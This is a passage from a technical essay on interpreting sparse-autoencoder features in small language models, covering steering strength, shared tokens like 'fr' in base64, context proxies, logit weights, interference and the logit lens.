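The closest theory to the "fr" question concerns steering, in which researchers add a multiple of some direction to a model's activations to change its output. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed the direction obtained by averaging a model's activations on texts with a concept and subtracting the average on texts without it. In a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, adding α times this direction multiplies each token's probability by

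exp(α × M(t))

before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. M(t) is the average log-probability of the token after texts with the concept, minus the average after texts without it. In other words, the direction's logit weight for a token is a log ratio much like the ideal boost.

This implies that as the steering strength grows, most tokens should first become more likely and then less likely, while the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely. A direction for base64 should therefore raise the probability of the shared token "fr" at first, then lower it as tokens like "zF" take up more of the total probability.

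They found this rise and fall in eleven language models, from a one-layer network to models with 8 billion parameters, using concepts such as joy and medicine. At very high strength, a few tokens dominated the output. These tended to be the tokens with the most extreme log-odds when they steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered intermediate layers. This supports reading logit weights as log-odds in a one-layer model, where the feature acts just before the output, but gives less reason to read them that way at the intermediate layers of a deep model.

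However, the evidence doesn't cover shared tokens. The theory assigns each token to only one concept. The multiplication rule doesn't depend on that assumption, but the experiments looked at the tokens that end up dominating, and "fr" would not be one of them. The experiments also used averaged directions instead of sparse autoencoder features.

### Where the prior comes from

The ideal boost for "fr" assumes that, without the base64 feature, the model would predict it at its general frequency. But other parts of the model also use the preceding text and may already have changed that prediction. Suppose "fr" has a probability of 1/1,000 in the 1% of text that contains language tags and 1/10,000,000 everywhere else. Its general frequency is still about 1/100,000. If earlier tokens have ruled out a language tag, however, the right starting point is 1/10,000,000, and the ideal boost is 7.8,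 the same as for "zF".

The French use of "fr" therefore justifies a smaller boost only if the rest of the model still assigns some probability to French where the base64 feature fires. This is plausible in a one-layer model, which can do little to work out the context before its only MLP. The choice of starting point also matters a lot. The definition used by Taimeskhanov and colleagues averages log-probabilities, so a few texts in which "fr" is common hardly affect the average, and M would be about 7.7 in this example.

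*A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) points out that a model with a bias term in its last layer, a fixed number added to each token's logit, could store the token's general frequency there. The predicted probability is then proportional to a general part times a contextual part, so context features only need to supply the ratio of the token's probability in context to its general frequency.

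According to *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023), GPT-2 has no such term. In BERT, frequency is encoded instead by a bias in the preceding normalising step, which plays a weaker role in larger models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes individual neurons that move a model's output towards or away from the general frequencies of tokens. If such a neuron lowers "fr" along with other common tokens when the model is confident of base64, the base64 feature can give "fr" a larger weight without making it too likely.

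### What a mistaken boost costs

The second reading of "cautious" is about errors. A model's loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a token has probability q and the model adds 3.2 to its logit, the loss rises by ln(1 + 23.5q) when a different token comes next.

| Probability before the boost | Loss added if another token follows | Loss saved if this token follows | Average cost if the original probability was right |
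|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 3.2 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.99 | 0.89 |

On average, an unnecessary boost raises the loss over 4,000 times more for the likelier token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a general version of this for small steering strengths. The loss grows with the square of the strength and with the variance of M under the model's current predictions. For a push on a single token, that variance is proportional to q(1 − q), so boosting a token with almost no probability adds almost nothing to the loss.

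At its general frequency, though, "fr" belongs in the first row, where the penalty for a mistake is very small. The penalty becomes serious only where "fr" is already likely, such as inside a language tag.

For rare tokens, the two readings are the same calculation. Let q be the token's probability without the feature and r its true probability where the feature fires. A boost of b raises the expected loss by about q × (eᵇ − 1) because of the cases where another token follows, and lowers it by r × b because of the cases where this token does. The expected loss is lowest at b = ln(r/q), the same ideal boost as before. The ratio r/q already accounts for the fact that a mistaken boost raises the loss 100 times more for "fr" than for "zF".

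The second reading adds to the explanation only when the feature also fires outside base64. Suppose it fires equally strongly on 1,000 positions, of which 999 are base64 and one is a language tag where "fr" correctly has a probability of 10%. The single boost for "fr" that minimises the average loss is then 1.4 instead of 3.2. With ten such language tags in the 1,000 positions, it is only 0.2. The best boost for "zF" stays at 7.8 in both cases, because "zF" is so unlikely in a language tag that boosting it there does no harm. Even rare activations outside base64 could therefore greatly reduce the weight of "fr", if they occur where "fr" is likely. The effect would be smaller if the feature fired more weakly there.

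### Measurements that could separate the readings

A researcher could start by regressing the base64 feature's logit weights on the log of each token's frequency in base64 and the log of its frequency elsewhere. The regression should include only tokens made up entirely of base64 characters, so that the many irrelevant tokens don't determine the result. If the weights depend only on the ratio of these frequencies, the two coefficients should be equal in size and opposite in sign. The base64 frequencies should come from real data, because encoded text is not random and each token affects which tokens can follow it, as one of the other base64 features shows with digits.

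The researcher would test for an effect of false alarms by adding a third quantity to the regression, the average probability the model gives each token at positions where the feature fires outside base64. These probabilities should come from runs with the feature ablated, so that they leave out its own effect. False alarms matter if a higher average predicts a lower weight even after the regression accounts for both frequencies.

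A simpler test would compare two tokens that are equally common in base64 and equally common in text overall, one used mostly in web code, where embedded images often put base64 nearby, and the other used mostly in prose. If the weights follow the ratio computed from overall frequencies, they should be equal. If they reflect the harm from false alarms, the token from web code should have a lower weight, provided the feature sometimes fires in web code by mistake. That token's weight could also be lower because the rest of the model already gives it a higher probability inside base64, so the researcher would also need to compare the two tokens' probabilities there with the feature ablated.

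No published study appears to have run these tests on feature weights. The closest is *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), which tests whether a model's log-probabilities depend on a token's overall frequency beyond what the frequencies of five-token sequences explain. But those log-probabilities come from the whole model, which should give "fr" roughly the right probability in base64 regardless of how much each feature contributes.

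In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear readouts on the internals of two Pythia models, with separate readouts for a token's log frequency and its pointwise mutual information with the tokens before it. This mutual information has the same form as the ideal boost, with the preceding tokens as the context. However, the readouts describe the token the model has just read, not a feature's effect on the next token.

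A regression would also have to account for parts of the model that favour common tokens regardless of context. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that a few dimensions with unusually large activations push several language models towards frequent tokens. A feature direction that overlaps with such a dimension would raise or lower all common tokens together, for reasons unrelated to base64. The researcher could check for this by running the same regression on features for unrelated contexts and seeing whether general frequency has a similar coefficient.

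## How do shared tokens distort a computed check on a feature?

The log ratio that gives a token's ideal boost can also score a whole string. It measures how much more probable the string is in one context than in text at large. Bricken and colleagues used this score as a proxy for each context, since nobody could label millions of tokens by hand. They used the proxy to check a feature's specificity, which is how often the context is present when the feature fires, and its sensitivity, which is how often the feature fires when the context is present. Shared tokens can spoil both checks. For example, if the proxy gives "fr" on a French web page a positive score for base64, a base64 feature that correctly stays off there looks insensitive.

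### How the proxies work

For a string s, the proxy is

log [P(s in the context) / P(s)]

Bricken's team estimated P(s) by multiplying the general frequencies of the tokens in s. For base64 and DNA, they estimated the other probability character by character. Each of the 64 base64 characters has a probability of 1/64, and any other character has 10⁻¹⁰. In DNA, each of the four bases has a probability of 1/4, and the examples below assume 10⁻¹⁰ for any other character. The general frequencies in this table are again invented.

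| Token | Probability in base64 | General frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| zF | 1/4,096 | 1/10,000,000 | 7.8 |
| fr | 1/4,096 | 1/100,000 | 3.2 |
| the | 1/262,144 | 1/1,000 | −5.6 |
| the, with a space in front | 1/262,144 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/30 | −32.1 |

"fr" scores positive because it is rarer in ordinary text than in random base64, and "the" scores negative because it is much more common in ordinary text. A two-character token scores positive if it makes up less than 1 in 4,096 tokens of ordinary text, and a three-character token if it makes up less than 1 in 262,144.

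A feature's activation may depend on earlier tokens, so the team computed the score for different stretches of text ending at the current token and kept the highest. This helps when "the" appears by chance in base64. If two tokens as distinctive as "zF" come before it, the three-token stretch scores 7.8 + 7.8 − 5.6 = 10, and the proxy correctly classifies "the" as base64.

A drawback of taking the highest score is that it can never fall below the current token's own score, because that token alone is one of the possible stretches. "fr" therefore gets at least 3.2 in every language tag. The proxy can also stay positive after the context has ended. Fifty tokens like "zF" add up to 390, and each "the" with a space in front subtracts only 32, so the score would stay positive for another 12 such words. Capping the length of the stretch would limit this.

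For Arabic and Hebrew, the team used Bayes' rule, because it is easy to look up which Unicode block a character belongs to. P(s) then cancels out, and the proxy becomes

log [P(Arabic given s) / P(Arabic)]

The first probability is 1 if every character in s is Arabic and 10⁻¹⁰ if any is not. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens, so the score is 6.6 in the first case and −16.4 in the second. A full stop at the end of an Arabic sentence scores −16.4 no matter how much Arabic comes before it.

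When s was a single token that held only part of a character, the team sampled its occurrences and measured the share that were in the script. Shared bytes cause the same problem here as "fr" does in base64. The byte A3 ends both the Arabic letter أ and the Tamil letter ண. If 5% of its occurrences were Arabic, the byte alone would score log(0.05/0.0013), or 3.6. The complete Tamil letter would score −16.4, but the proxy uses the higher score, so it would count the Tamil byte as Arabic.

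### The two-token rule for DNA

With the frequencies used earlier, "CAT" alone scores log 1,562.5, or 7.4, for DNA. The bare token gets at least this score wherever it appears, even on a poster for a lost pet. Many mentions in running prose score lower because the tokeniser attaches the preceding space to the word, and a space lowers the score by 23 points. But the bare token appears at the start of a line, after a quotation mark and in file names such as "CAT.jpg".

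Bricken and colleagues noticed this problem, so for DNA they scored only groups of at least two tokens. The table shows the effect, assuming that a quotation mark makes up 1 in 200 tokens and that "TGG" and "AGT" (with its space) each make up 1 in a million.

| Text | Score for DNA |
|---|---|
| CAT, scored alone | 7.4 |
| a quotation mark, then CAT | −10.4 |
| CATGAT | 17.0 |
| TGGAGT | 19.3 |
| TGG AGT | −3.7 |

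The scores fell into two well-separated groups, so the team kept only the sign, which amounts to a threshold of zero. A positive score means only that the string has made DNA more likely than it was before. If the odds of DNA start at 1 to 10,000, the score has to pass 9.2 before DNA is more likely than not, and "CAT" alone doesn't reach that. But two tokens made of bases usually score well above 9.2, so the choice of threshold hardly matters.

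The rule has drawbacks. The proxy now rejects the first token of nearly every DNA sequence, because the token before it is usually not made up of base letters. It also still accepts two ambiguous tokens in a row. For example, the film title *Gattaca*, printed in capitals, consists entirely of base letters, so it would pass with any tokeniser that splits it into more than one token. Because the proxy is now only positive or negative, it cannot be used to test whether a feature's intermediate activations match intermediate degrees of evidence.

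The same rule would help less with base64, whose alphabet is much larger. In a web address containing "/fr", both the slash and the letters are base64 characters. If slashes make up 1 in 500 tokens, "/" and "fr" together score 5.3, more than "fr" does alone.

### Four correlations

The team measured how well each proxy agreed with its feature using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. For Arabic, they computed it over 40 million tokens.

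| Feature | Correlation | Errors in the proxy | Tokens covered by other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.8 | Rejects DNA with spaces, punctuation or missing bases | None |
| Arabic | 0.74 | Rejects punctuation in Arabic text | The prefix "al-"; first bytes of split characters |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | Rejects spaces and punctuation in Hebrew text | The byte D7, which begins most Hebrew letters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | Accepts hexadecimal | Single digits; some encoded plain text |

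Even a perfect feature would not have a correlation of 1 with a proxy that is only on or off, because the feature's activations vary in strength. If it fired on exactly the right tokens, with strengths spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation for a rare context would be about 0.87. If the strengths followed an exponential distribution, with weak activations more common than strong ones, it would be about 0.71. The correlations for DNA and Arabic are therefore about as high as one could expect.

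The figures for Hebrew and base64 need another explanation. When two on-or-off signals are both rare, their correlation is roughly the square root of specificity times sensitivity. For base64, 0.38 squared is 0.14. So even if the proxy accepted every token on which the feature fired, the feature would be firing on only about 14% of the tokens that the proxy accepts. (This treats the feature as on or off, so it is only a rough guide.)

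Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the base64 shortfall to the proxy being too broad. Hexadecimal uses only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, all of which are also in base64. The proxy counts hexadecimal as base64 because it compares base64 only with text at large, and hexadecimal looks very unlike ordinary text. But the model has a separate feature for hexadecimal, A/1/3817. Comparing hexadecimal directly with base64 would quickly distinguish them. Each hexadecimal character is four times as probable in random hexadecimal as in random base64, so a string of 32 characters favours hexadecimal by 44 points. The team had found the same kind of character model useful for hexadecimal but didn't use it in the paper.

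The DNA proxy, by contrast, is too narrow because it penalizes spaces. In a sequence printed in groups of three, every token after the first may include a space, so the proxy's score never recovers. In a sequence printed in blocks of ten, the score would recover because the bases after each space soon outweigh the penalty.

The feature's activation on the prefix "5'-" shows a different mismatch. The proxy scores the text up to the current token, while the feature helps predict the next token.

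To find out whether the feature or the proxy was usually wrong when they disagreed, the team read random examples at four levels of activation, including zero. In all but two of the disagreements, the feature was active on DNA that the proxy excluded because of its strict alphabet. The correlation of 0.8 therefore understates how well the feature tracks DNA. However, the sample was small, and no similar check shows how much of the gap for base64 comes from hexadecimal.

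For Arabic and Hebrew, part of the shortfall comes from the tokeniser's vocabulary. When the tokeniser splits an Arabic character into two bytes, the main feature typically doesn't fire on the first byte, and A/1/3399 fires there instead. The proxy counts both bytes as Arabic, so the main feature appears to miss half of the character. The main feature also failed to fire on five examples of "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, fired instead.

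### Finding out what is at fault

A low correlation can result from a bad proxy, a bad feature, or a vocabulary that divides the context among several features. A high correlation is also inconclusive, because the proxy and the feature can be wrong in the same way on shared tokens.

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 DNA tokens, 100 of which are shared tokens such as "CAT", and that these shared tokens also occur 900 times in ordinary English. A proxy that scores each token on its own counts all 1,900 as DNA. The table compares two hypothetical features by the share of these 1,900 tokens on which each fires.

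| Tokens accepted by the proxy | Fires only in DNA | Fires on every DNA-like token |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,900 | 53% | 100% |
| 900 distinctive tokens | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 shared tokens | 10% | 100% |

The proxy scores the perfect feature at 53% and the worse one at 100%. Scoring distinctive and shared tokens separately shows that the two features differ only on shared tokens. A person who read a few dozen of those shared tokens in context would see which feature was right.

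A researcher could apply this to a real feature in five steps:

1. Sort the tokens by how often they occur inside and outside the context, using text whose source is known. Then calculate specificity and sensitivity separately for distinctive and shared tokens.
2. Read a random sample of disagreements in both directions, with the text on either side. If possible, hide whether the feature fired, so that it doesn't influence the judgement.
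3. Where the feature fires and the proxy is negative, ablate the feature. If the model then predicts tokens typical of the context less well, as it does after "5'-", the activation was useful even though the proxy rejected it.
4. Where the proxy is positive and the feature is silent, list the other active features. If one of them regularly fires on a particular type of token, such as digits or first bytes, score the features together.
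5. Correct the proxy and repeat the comparison on new text. Otherwise the researcher may simply have adjusted the proxy until it agreed with the feature.

Step 4 needs a rule for choosing which features to combine. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) proposes one for image models. If one feature responds to stripes and another to the belly, neither matches the label "striped belly" well, so the method adds features one at a time and compares the combination with the label. It favours features that rarely fire when the label doesn't apply, since other features can cover the cases each one misses. The same approach would suit the base64 features.

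A second set of labels can also reveal a faulty proxy. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) uses this method on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. A feature may seem to fire wrongly only because the SwissProt database has no label at that point in the protein, so the study rescores the same activations with DSSP, which labels structure much more densely. Any change in the score must then come from the labels. The study also shifts the labels along the sequence and searches again for the best-matching feature, because the best of thousands of features will match even misplaced labels to some extent.

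### Language models as judges

The 2023 proxies work only for contexts with a simple alphabet or script. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) uses the most similar recent method, which adds up log-odds over a short pattern of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. It learns a pattern from the places where each feature fires strongly, rather than fixing it in advance. There are only about 20 standard amino acids and they occur in all kinds of protein, so a single one reveals little about its context. Scoring a pattern of several serves the same purpose as the two-token rule.

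No such formula exists for abstract concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and replaced the proxy with ratings by another model, Claude 3 Opus. Opus rated about 1,000 activations per feature on a scale from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the highlighted text). The strongest activations all matched the proposed interpretation well, and weaker ones were less specific.

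The judge's input includes the surrounding passage, so it can distinguish a pet from a DNA sequence. But the scale allows at most 2 when the concept is only near the highlighted text, which would penalise a correct activation on "5'-". The ratings also cover only tokens on which the feature fired, so they don't measure sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure, partly because unbiased examples of a concept are difficult to generate.

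To find out how common various concepts were in the training data, the same study searched for each name with a space on either side. The search for the element "lead" also found the verb. The main comparison used words with few other common meanings, so it doesn't show how well features handle ambiguous words.

A judge may not use the context even when it can read it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on descriptions that name both a class of amino acid and the setting in which it occurs, checking each part separately. Five descriptions failed on the setting, although two of those failures rested on only four and seven amino acids. The judge did better on features that fired reliably on one class of amino acid, and it rated only one of 111 features that did not as interpretable. The study concludes that the judge was largely detecting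 the amino acid itself. A judge of text features could likewise approve "CAT in DNA sequences" just because every example contains "CAT".

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) makes context an explicit part of a feature's description. Its patterns can specify an exact string, the forms of a word or a category of meaning, and can restrict any of these to a context. For example, a pattern for colours in politics matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". GPT-4o-mini wrote the patterns and judged whether they matched. The patterns were about as accurate as descriptions in ordinary language, and shorter. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods.

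However, some of the tests compare activating passages with random ones, and few random passages contain "green". A pattern that matches every "green" would therefore score nearly as well as one restricted to politics. Adding passages that use "green" in another sense would lower the broader pattern's score.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test features without using descriptions of them. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in Gemma 2 2B, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages. Human raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages, so the failures are mostly due to the features rather than the generated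 passages.

This method finds missed cases but not false alarms on shared tokens. If every original passage contains "CAT" in a DNA sequence, the new ones probably will too, so a feature that fires on any "CAT" will pass. The passages also include only ten tokens on either side of the activation. Tian and colleagues kept only features that still fired on at least 90% of their own shortened extracts, which may have excluded features that use more distant text to resolve an ambiguous token.

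### Labels that separate token from context

Some labels depend only on the token's spelling. "CAT" starts with C whether it is an animal or DNA, so a researcher testing features for first letters need not worry about ambiguity. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that features that seemed to track first letters varied widely in specificity and sensitivity, and that no autoencoder matched a simple classifier trained on the labels. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes how a feature for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, because more specific features fire on those words instead. Since the labels are certain, a faulty proxy cannot explain such misses.

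*SynthSAEBench* (2026) replaces text with artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features and checks whether autoencoders recover those features. This isolates errors made by the autoencoder, but it cannot show how a feature responds to a word with two uses.

Part-of-speech labels depend on context, since "left" can be a verb or an adjective. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech, both in a sparse autoencoder and among the model's neurons. About 18% were common to all four lists in the autoencoder, compared with 38% among the neurons. Their figures combine all words, so they don't show whether ambiguous words account for the autoencoder's remaining overlap.

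The most direct test keeps the token the same and changes its meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. Each shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small. It has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the rest, such as "space" for outer space and for the gap between someone's teeth. The test is whether the word's strongest feature changes when the meaning does and stays the same when it doesn't.

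The check needs both pairs with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings. An autoencoder with random activations almost always has different strongest features for the two members of a pair, so it does very well on pairs with different meanings and fails on pairs with the same meaning. On a score that combines both kinds of error, a standard autoencoder did better than two newer designs intended to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. The newer designs would have come out ahead if only reconstruction had been checked.

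Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may be unrelated to the word's meaning. If it represents the token "space", the test records a failure even when a weaker feature distinguishes the two meanings perfectly. A person must also decide whether two meanings are the same, which is harder for two senses of "space" than for a pet and a DNA sequence.

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps a noun the same and changes the language of the text before it. In Gemma 2 2B, putting Spanish text before a French or Korean noun reduced the activation of the French or Korean feature on that noun. A proxy based on Unicode blocks would give the Korean noun the same score with or without the Spanish text, because the noun's characters are the same. The lower activation would then count against the feature, even though the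 Spanish text makes the next word less likely to be Korean.

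## How should a feature's logit weights be read?

A proxy helps to check when a feature fires, while logit weights describe how the feature then affects the model's output. Researchers usually read these weights from a short list of the tokens with the highest values. A base64 feature's list is unlikely to include "fr", even if the feature raises the logit of "fr" by exactly the right amount.

### From a direction to a weight

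Bricken and colleagues calculated the logit weights of each feature in five steps:

1. Take the feature's direction d.
2. Multiply it by the MLP's output weights. This turns its 512 numbers into 128, which are what one unit of activation adds to the model's vector for the current token.
3. Apply a linear stand-in for the normalising step. It subtracts the vector's mean and multiplies each number by a fixed factor.
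4. Multiply by the unembedding matrix, which holds 128 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one raw weight per token.
5. Subtract the median raw weight from all of them, so that the median becomes zero.

The last step doesn't affect the probabilities, but it makes the zero point a convention. A token with a weight of zero can still lose probability when the feature fires, as the full stop does in Arabic text. Only the differences between weights have a fixed meaning. If two tokens have weights of 2.0 and 1.5 and the activation is 3, the feature multiplies the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's by exp(3 × 0.5), or about 4.5.

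Bricken and colleagues listed three ways the weights could overstate a feature's effect. The weights might be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations. The feature might fire only where other parts of the model already make the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely. Or the approximation used for the normalising step might be poor. They concluded from ablations that none of these was a problem for the Arabic feature. They also held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the string "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the generated text matched their interpretation.

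In a larger test covering many features, Anthropic's model Claude read an explanation of each feature, written from the text that activated it, and judged whether the feature should promote a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Half of the tokens came from the top of each feature's list and the rest were random. The test shows that top tokens tend to fit the explanation, but it provides little evidence about tokens with modest weights, such as "fr".

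### Why interference hides shared tokens

A feature raises a token's logit to the extent that the feature's 128-dimensional vector points in the same direction as the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. Only 128 directions in a 128-dimensional space can all be at right angles to each other, and a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. A feature that raises the logits of Arabic letters therefore also slightly raises or lowers the logits of tokens unrelated to Arabic, and these unwanted weights are called interference.

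Some of a feature's logit weights can be large. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.09, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. But among 50,000 random directions, the one closest to the feature's would have a cosine of about 0.36. The directions in a trained model aren't random, but they are also crowded into a limited number of dimensions.

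Suppose that, at full activation, interference changes each token's boost by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 (an invented figure). Of 50,000 unrelated tokens, about 34 would then get a boost above 3.2, the ideal boost for "fr" in the earlier example. Practically none would reach 7.8, the ideal boost for "zF". A short list of the most boosted tokens would therefore contain only strings like "zF", while a list long enough to include "fr" would also include unrelated tokens. Bricken and colleagues give "zf", "mF" and "Gp" as examples of tokens that their base64 features predict.

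*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reproduces this problem in networks small enough that the correct weights are known. The first network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to recover them. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of one to itself and zero to every other feature. In the trained network, the weights formed a large group around zero and a small group of high values, much like the plot for the 2023 model's Hebrew feature.

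Real weights and interference were easy to tell apart in that network, which isn't true of the base64 feature. So Olah and colleagues built a second network, in which 128 features share 16 dimensions and the real weights vary in size instead of all being equal. The smaller real weights overlapped with the interference, and no cut-off on size could separate them. The researchers describe their note as very preliminary, but language models should also have real weights of varying sizes, including some smaller than the interference.

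Not everyone treats such overlap as noise. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that overlap between features encodes useful relationships between concepts.

### Two copies of the same feature

If large weights are real and most small ones are noise, only the large ones should match between two models trained from different random seeds. The two Arabic features fit this pattern. The correlation between their activations is 0.91, but between their logit weights it is only 0.23. In a plot of one model's weights against the other's, the Arabic tokens gather in the corner where both weights are high. Most other tokens form a cloud around zero with little correlation.

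A calculation shows how agreement on every important token can produce such a low figure. Suppose that n of 50,000 tokens have a weight ten times the standard deviation of the noise in both models, and that the noise in the two models is independent. The correlation is then

100q(1 − q) / (100q(1 − q) + 1)

where q is n/50,000. With 150 important tokens, the correlation is 0.23. With only one, it is 0.002.

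The second case resembles a pair of features from two models that Bricken and colleagues found for "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name *PLOS ONE*. In citations such as "@pone.0082392", the features fire on "pone" and predict the full stop that follows. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Only the full stop has a high weight in both models. All other tokens have weights in the range of interference, so the correlation mostly measures noise, and its sign is unrelated to what the features do.

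Bricken and colleagues suggest that the weights on the other tokens may not matter, because those tokens are already implausible after "pone" and other parts of the model suppress them. Training does little to adjust a weight that never noticeably changes a prediction.

The comparison also suggests recovering modest weights by averaging matching features across models, though this would require training more models. Real weights should recur in every model, while independent noise should average out. Averaging matching base64 features from 16 models would cut the noise in the earlier example from 1 to 0.25, so the boost of 3.2 for "fr" would stand out clearly. But the noise may not be fully independent, because Olah and colleagues saw interference become more structured when they trained their first network for longer.

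### Harmful weights in a trained model

These comparisons suggest that many weights are noise, but they don't prove it for any particular weight. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested individual weights directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalising step, so they could calculate its weights without approximation.

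One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which ends with the tokens "IN" and "E". The token "IN" directly affects the logits of possible next tokens, and its largest weight is for "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because other parts of the model lower the logit of "utions". The weight belongs to a token rather than a learned feature, so a badly trained autoencoder can't have caused it.

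A feature's largest logit weights do not always match the text it responds to. One feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights are for tokens in Arabic script. A feature for Chinese text gives its largest weights to the East Asian full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights do improve predictions. Shared tokens could explain the difference. French shares many of its tokens with English, so the correct weights for those tokens are modest and interference can exceed them, while the bytes that begin Chinese characters are much more distinctive. The study does not test this explanation, and two features are too few to establish it.

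Turner and colleagues propose two measures that are better than size. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove the weight. Its effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w from a feature to a token, it is

½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the feature's activation and p is the probability that the model gives the token. A large weight on an implausible token scores low because p is close to zero. When they ranked the weights of "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the top tokens. The ranking is not a complete filter, though. For the French feature it moved the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights remained among the effective ones.

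### Weighing tokens by what actually follows

Ablation on real text avoids the problem of unused weights, because a large weight on a token that never becomes plausible has almost no effect on the result. However, comparing thousands of features across two models this way would have required a separate run for each feature on every piece of text.

Bricken and colleagues used a cheaper approximation. At each position, they multiplied the feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually came next:

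attribution = activation × logit weight of the next token

Listing these products over a sample of text gives each feature an attribution vector, which can be compared between models. Features that fired on the same tokens in both models usually had similar attribution vectors too, so they helped predict the same tokens. Their raw logit weights differed mostly on tokens that did not come next.

In an example with invented numbers, a French feature fires with an activation of 2 at 10,000 positions in French text. The token "son" (with its preceding space) is shared between French, where it means "his" or "her", and English, where it means a male child. It is 25 times as common in French as in text at large. French makes up one token in 1,000, and "puisque" ("since") occurs only in French, so it is 1,000 times as common there as in text at large. The feature gives both tokens the ideal boost.

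| | son | puisque |
|---|---|---|
| Logit weight | 1.6 | 3.45 |
| Boost at an activation of 2 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| Times it comes next | 50 | 2 |
| Total attribution | 160 | 13.8 |
| Total loss saved by the weight | 112 | 11.8 |

The token "puisque" ranks far above "son" by logit weight, and a list of top tokens would contain many words like "puisque". But the weight for "son" improves the predictions almost ten times as much, because "son" follows 25 times as often.

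The last row gives helpfulness, calculated with the exact formula. Helpfulness is lower than attribution because it subtracts a penalty for boosting each token at the thousands of positions where something else follows. For "son", this penalty is 48. Attribution leaves out the penalty, so it cannot reveal a harmful weight. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" has negative helpfulness, but its attribution is zero because "utions" never comes next. A full stop in Arabic text would also have an attribution near zero, even though the Arabic feature makes a full stop less likely.

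A shared token contributes more to reducing the loss only when it is common enough in the context to make up for its smaller boost. In random base64, the shared token "fr" is as likely to come next as "zF", so "zF", which has the larger weight, also reduces the loss more.

### Features deeper in a model

The discussion so far covers only one-layer models. Researchers often make the same calculation for features in deeper models by multiplying a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, as if no layers came between them. This applies the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the lens as showing what a model would predict if computation stopped at an intermediate layer.

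The technique assumes that a direction means the same thing at an intermediate layer as at the last one. This is less likely the further the layer is from the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the logit lens favours some tokens regardless of the input, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

A feature may also affect the output mainly through a later component, such as an attention head that copies the feature's information to another position. To read that effect, a researcher has to multiply the feature's direction by the head's weights before applying the unembedding matrix. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that a researcher who skips this step reads only a side effect and can produce an interpretation that is plausible but wrong.

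The standard lens is still useful in practice. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that it strongly predicts how well steering works, despite the mismatch between layers.

The Jacobian lens corrects for some of the change between layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, measures how a small change to the vector at one layer alters the final vector at the same position and later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts before applying the unembedding matrix. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. But the readings remain noisy in roughly the first third of the model. The average also comes from general text, so it may poorly describe what a feature does in a rare context such as base64.

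### What a feature reads and what it promotes

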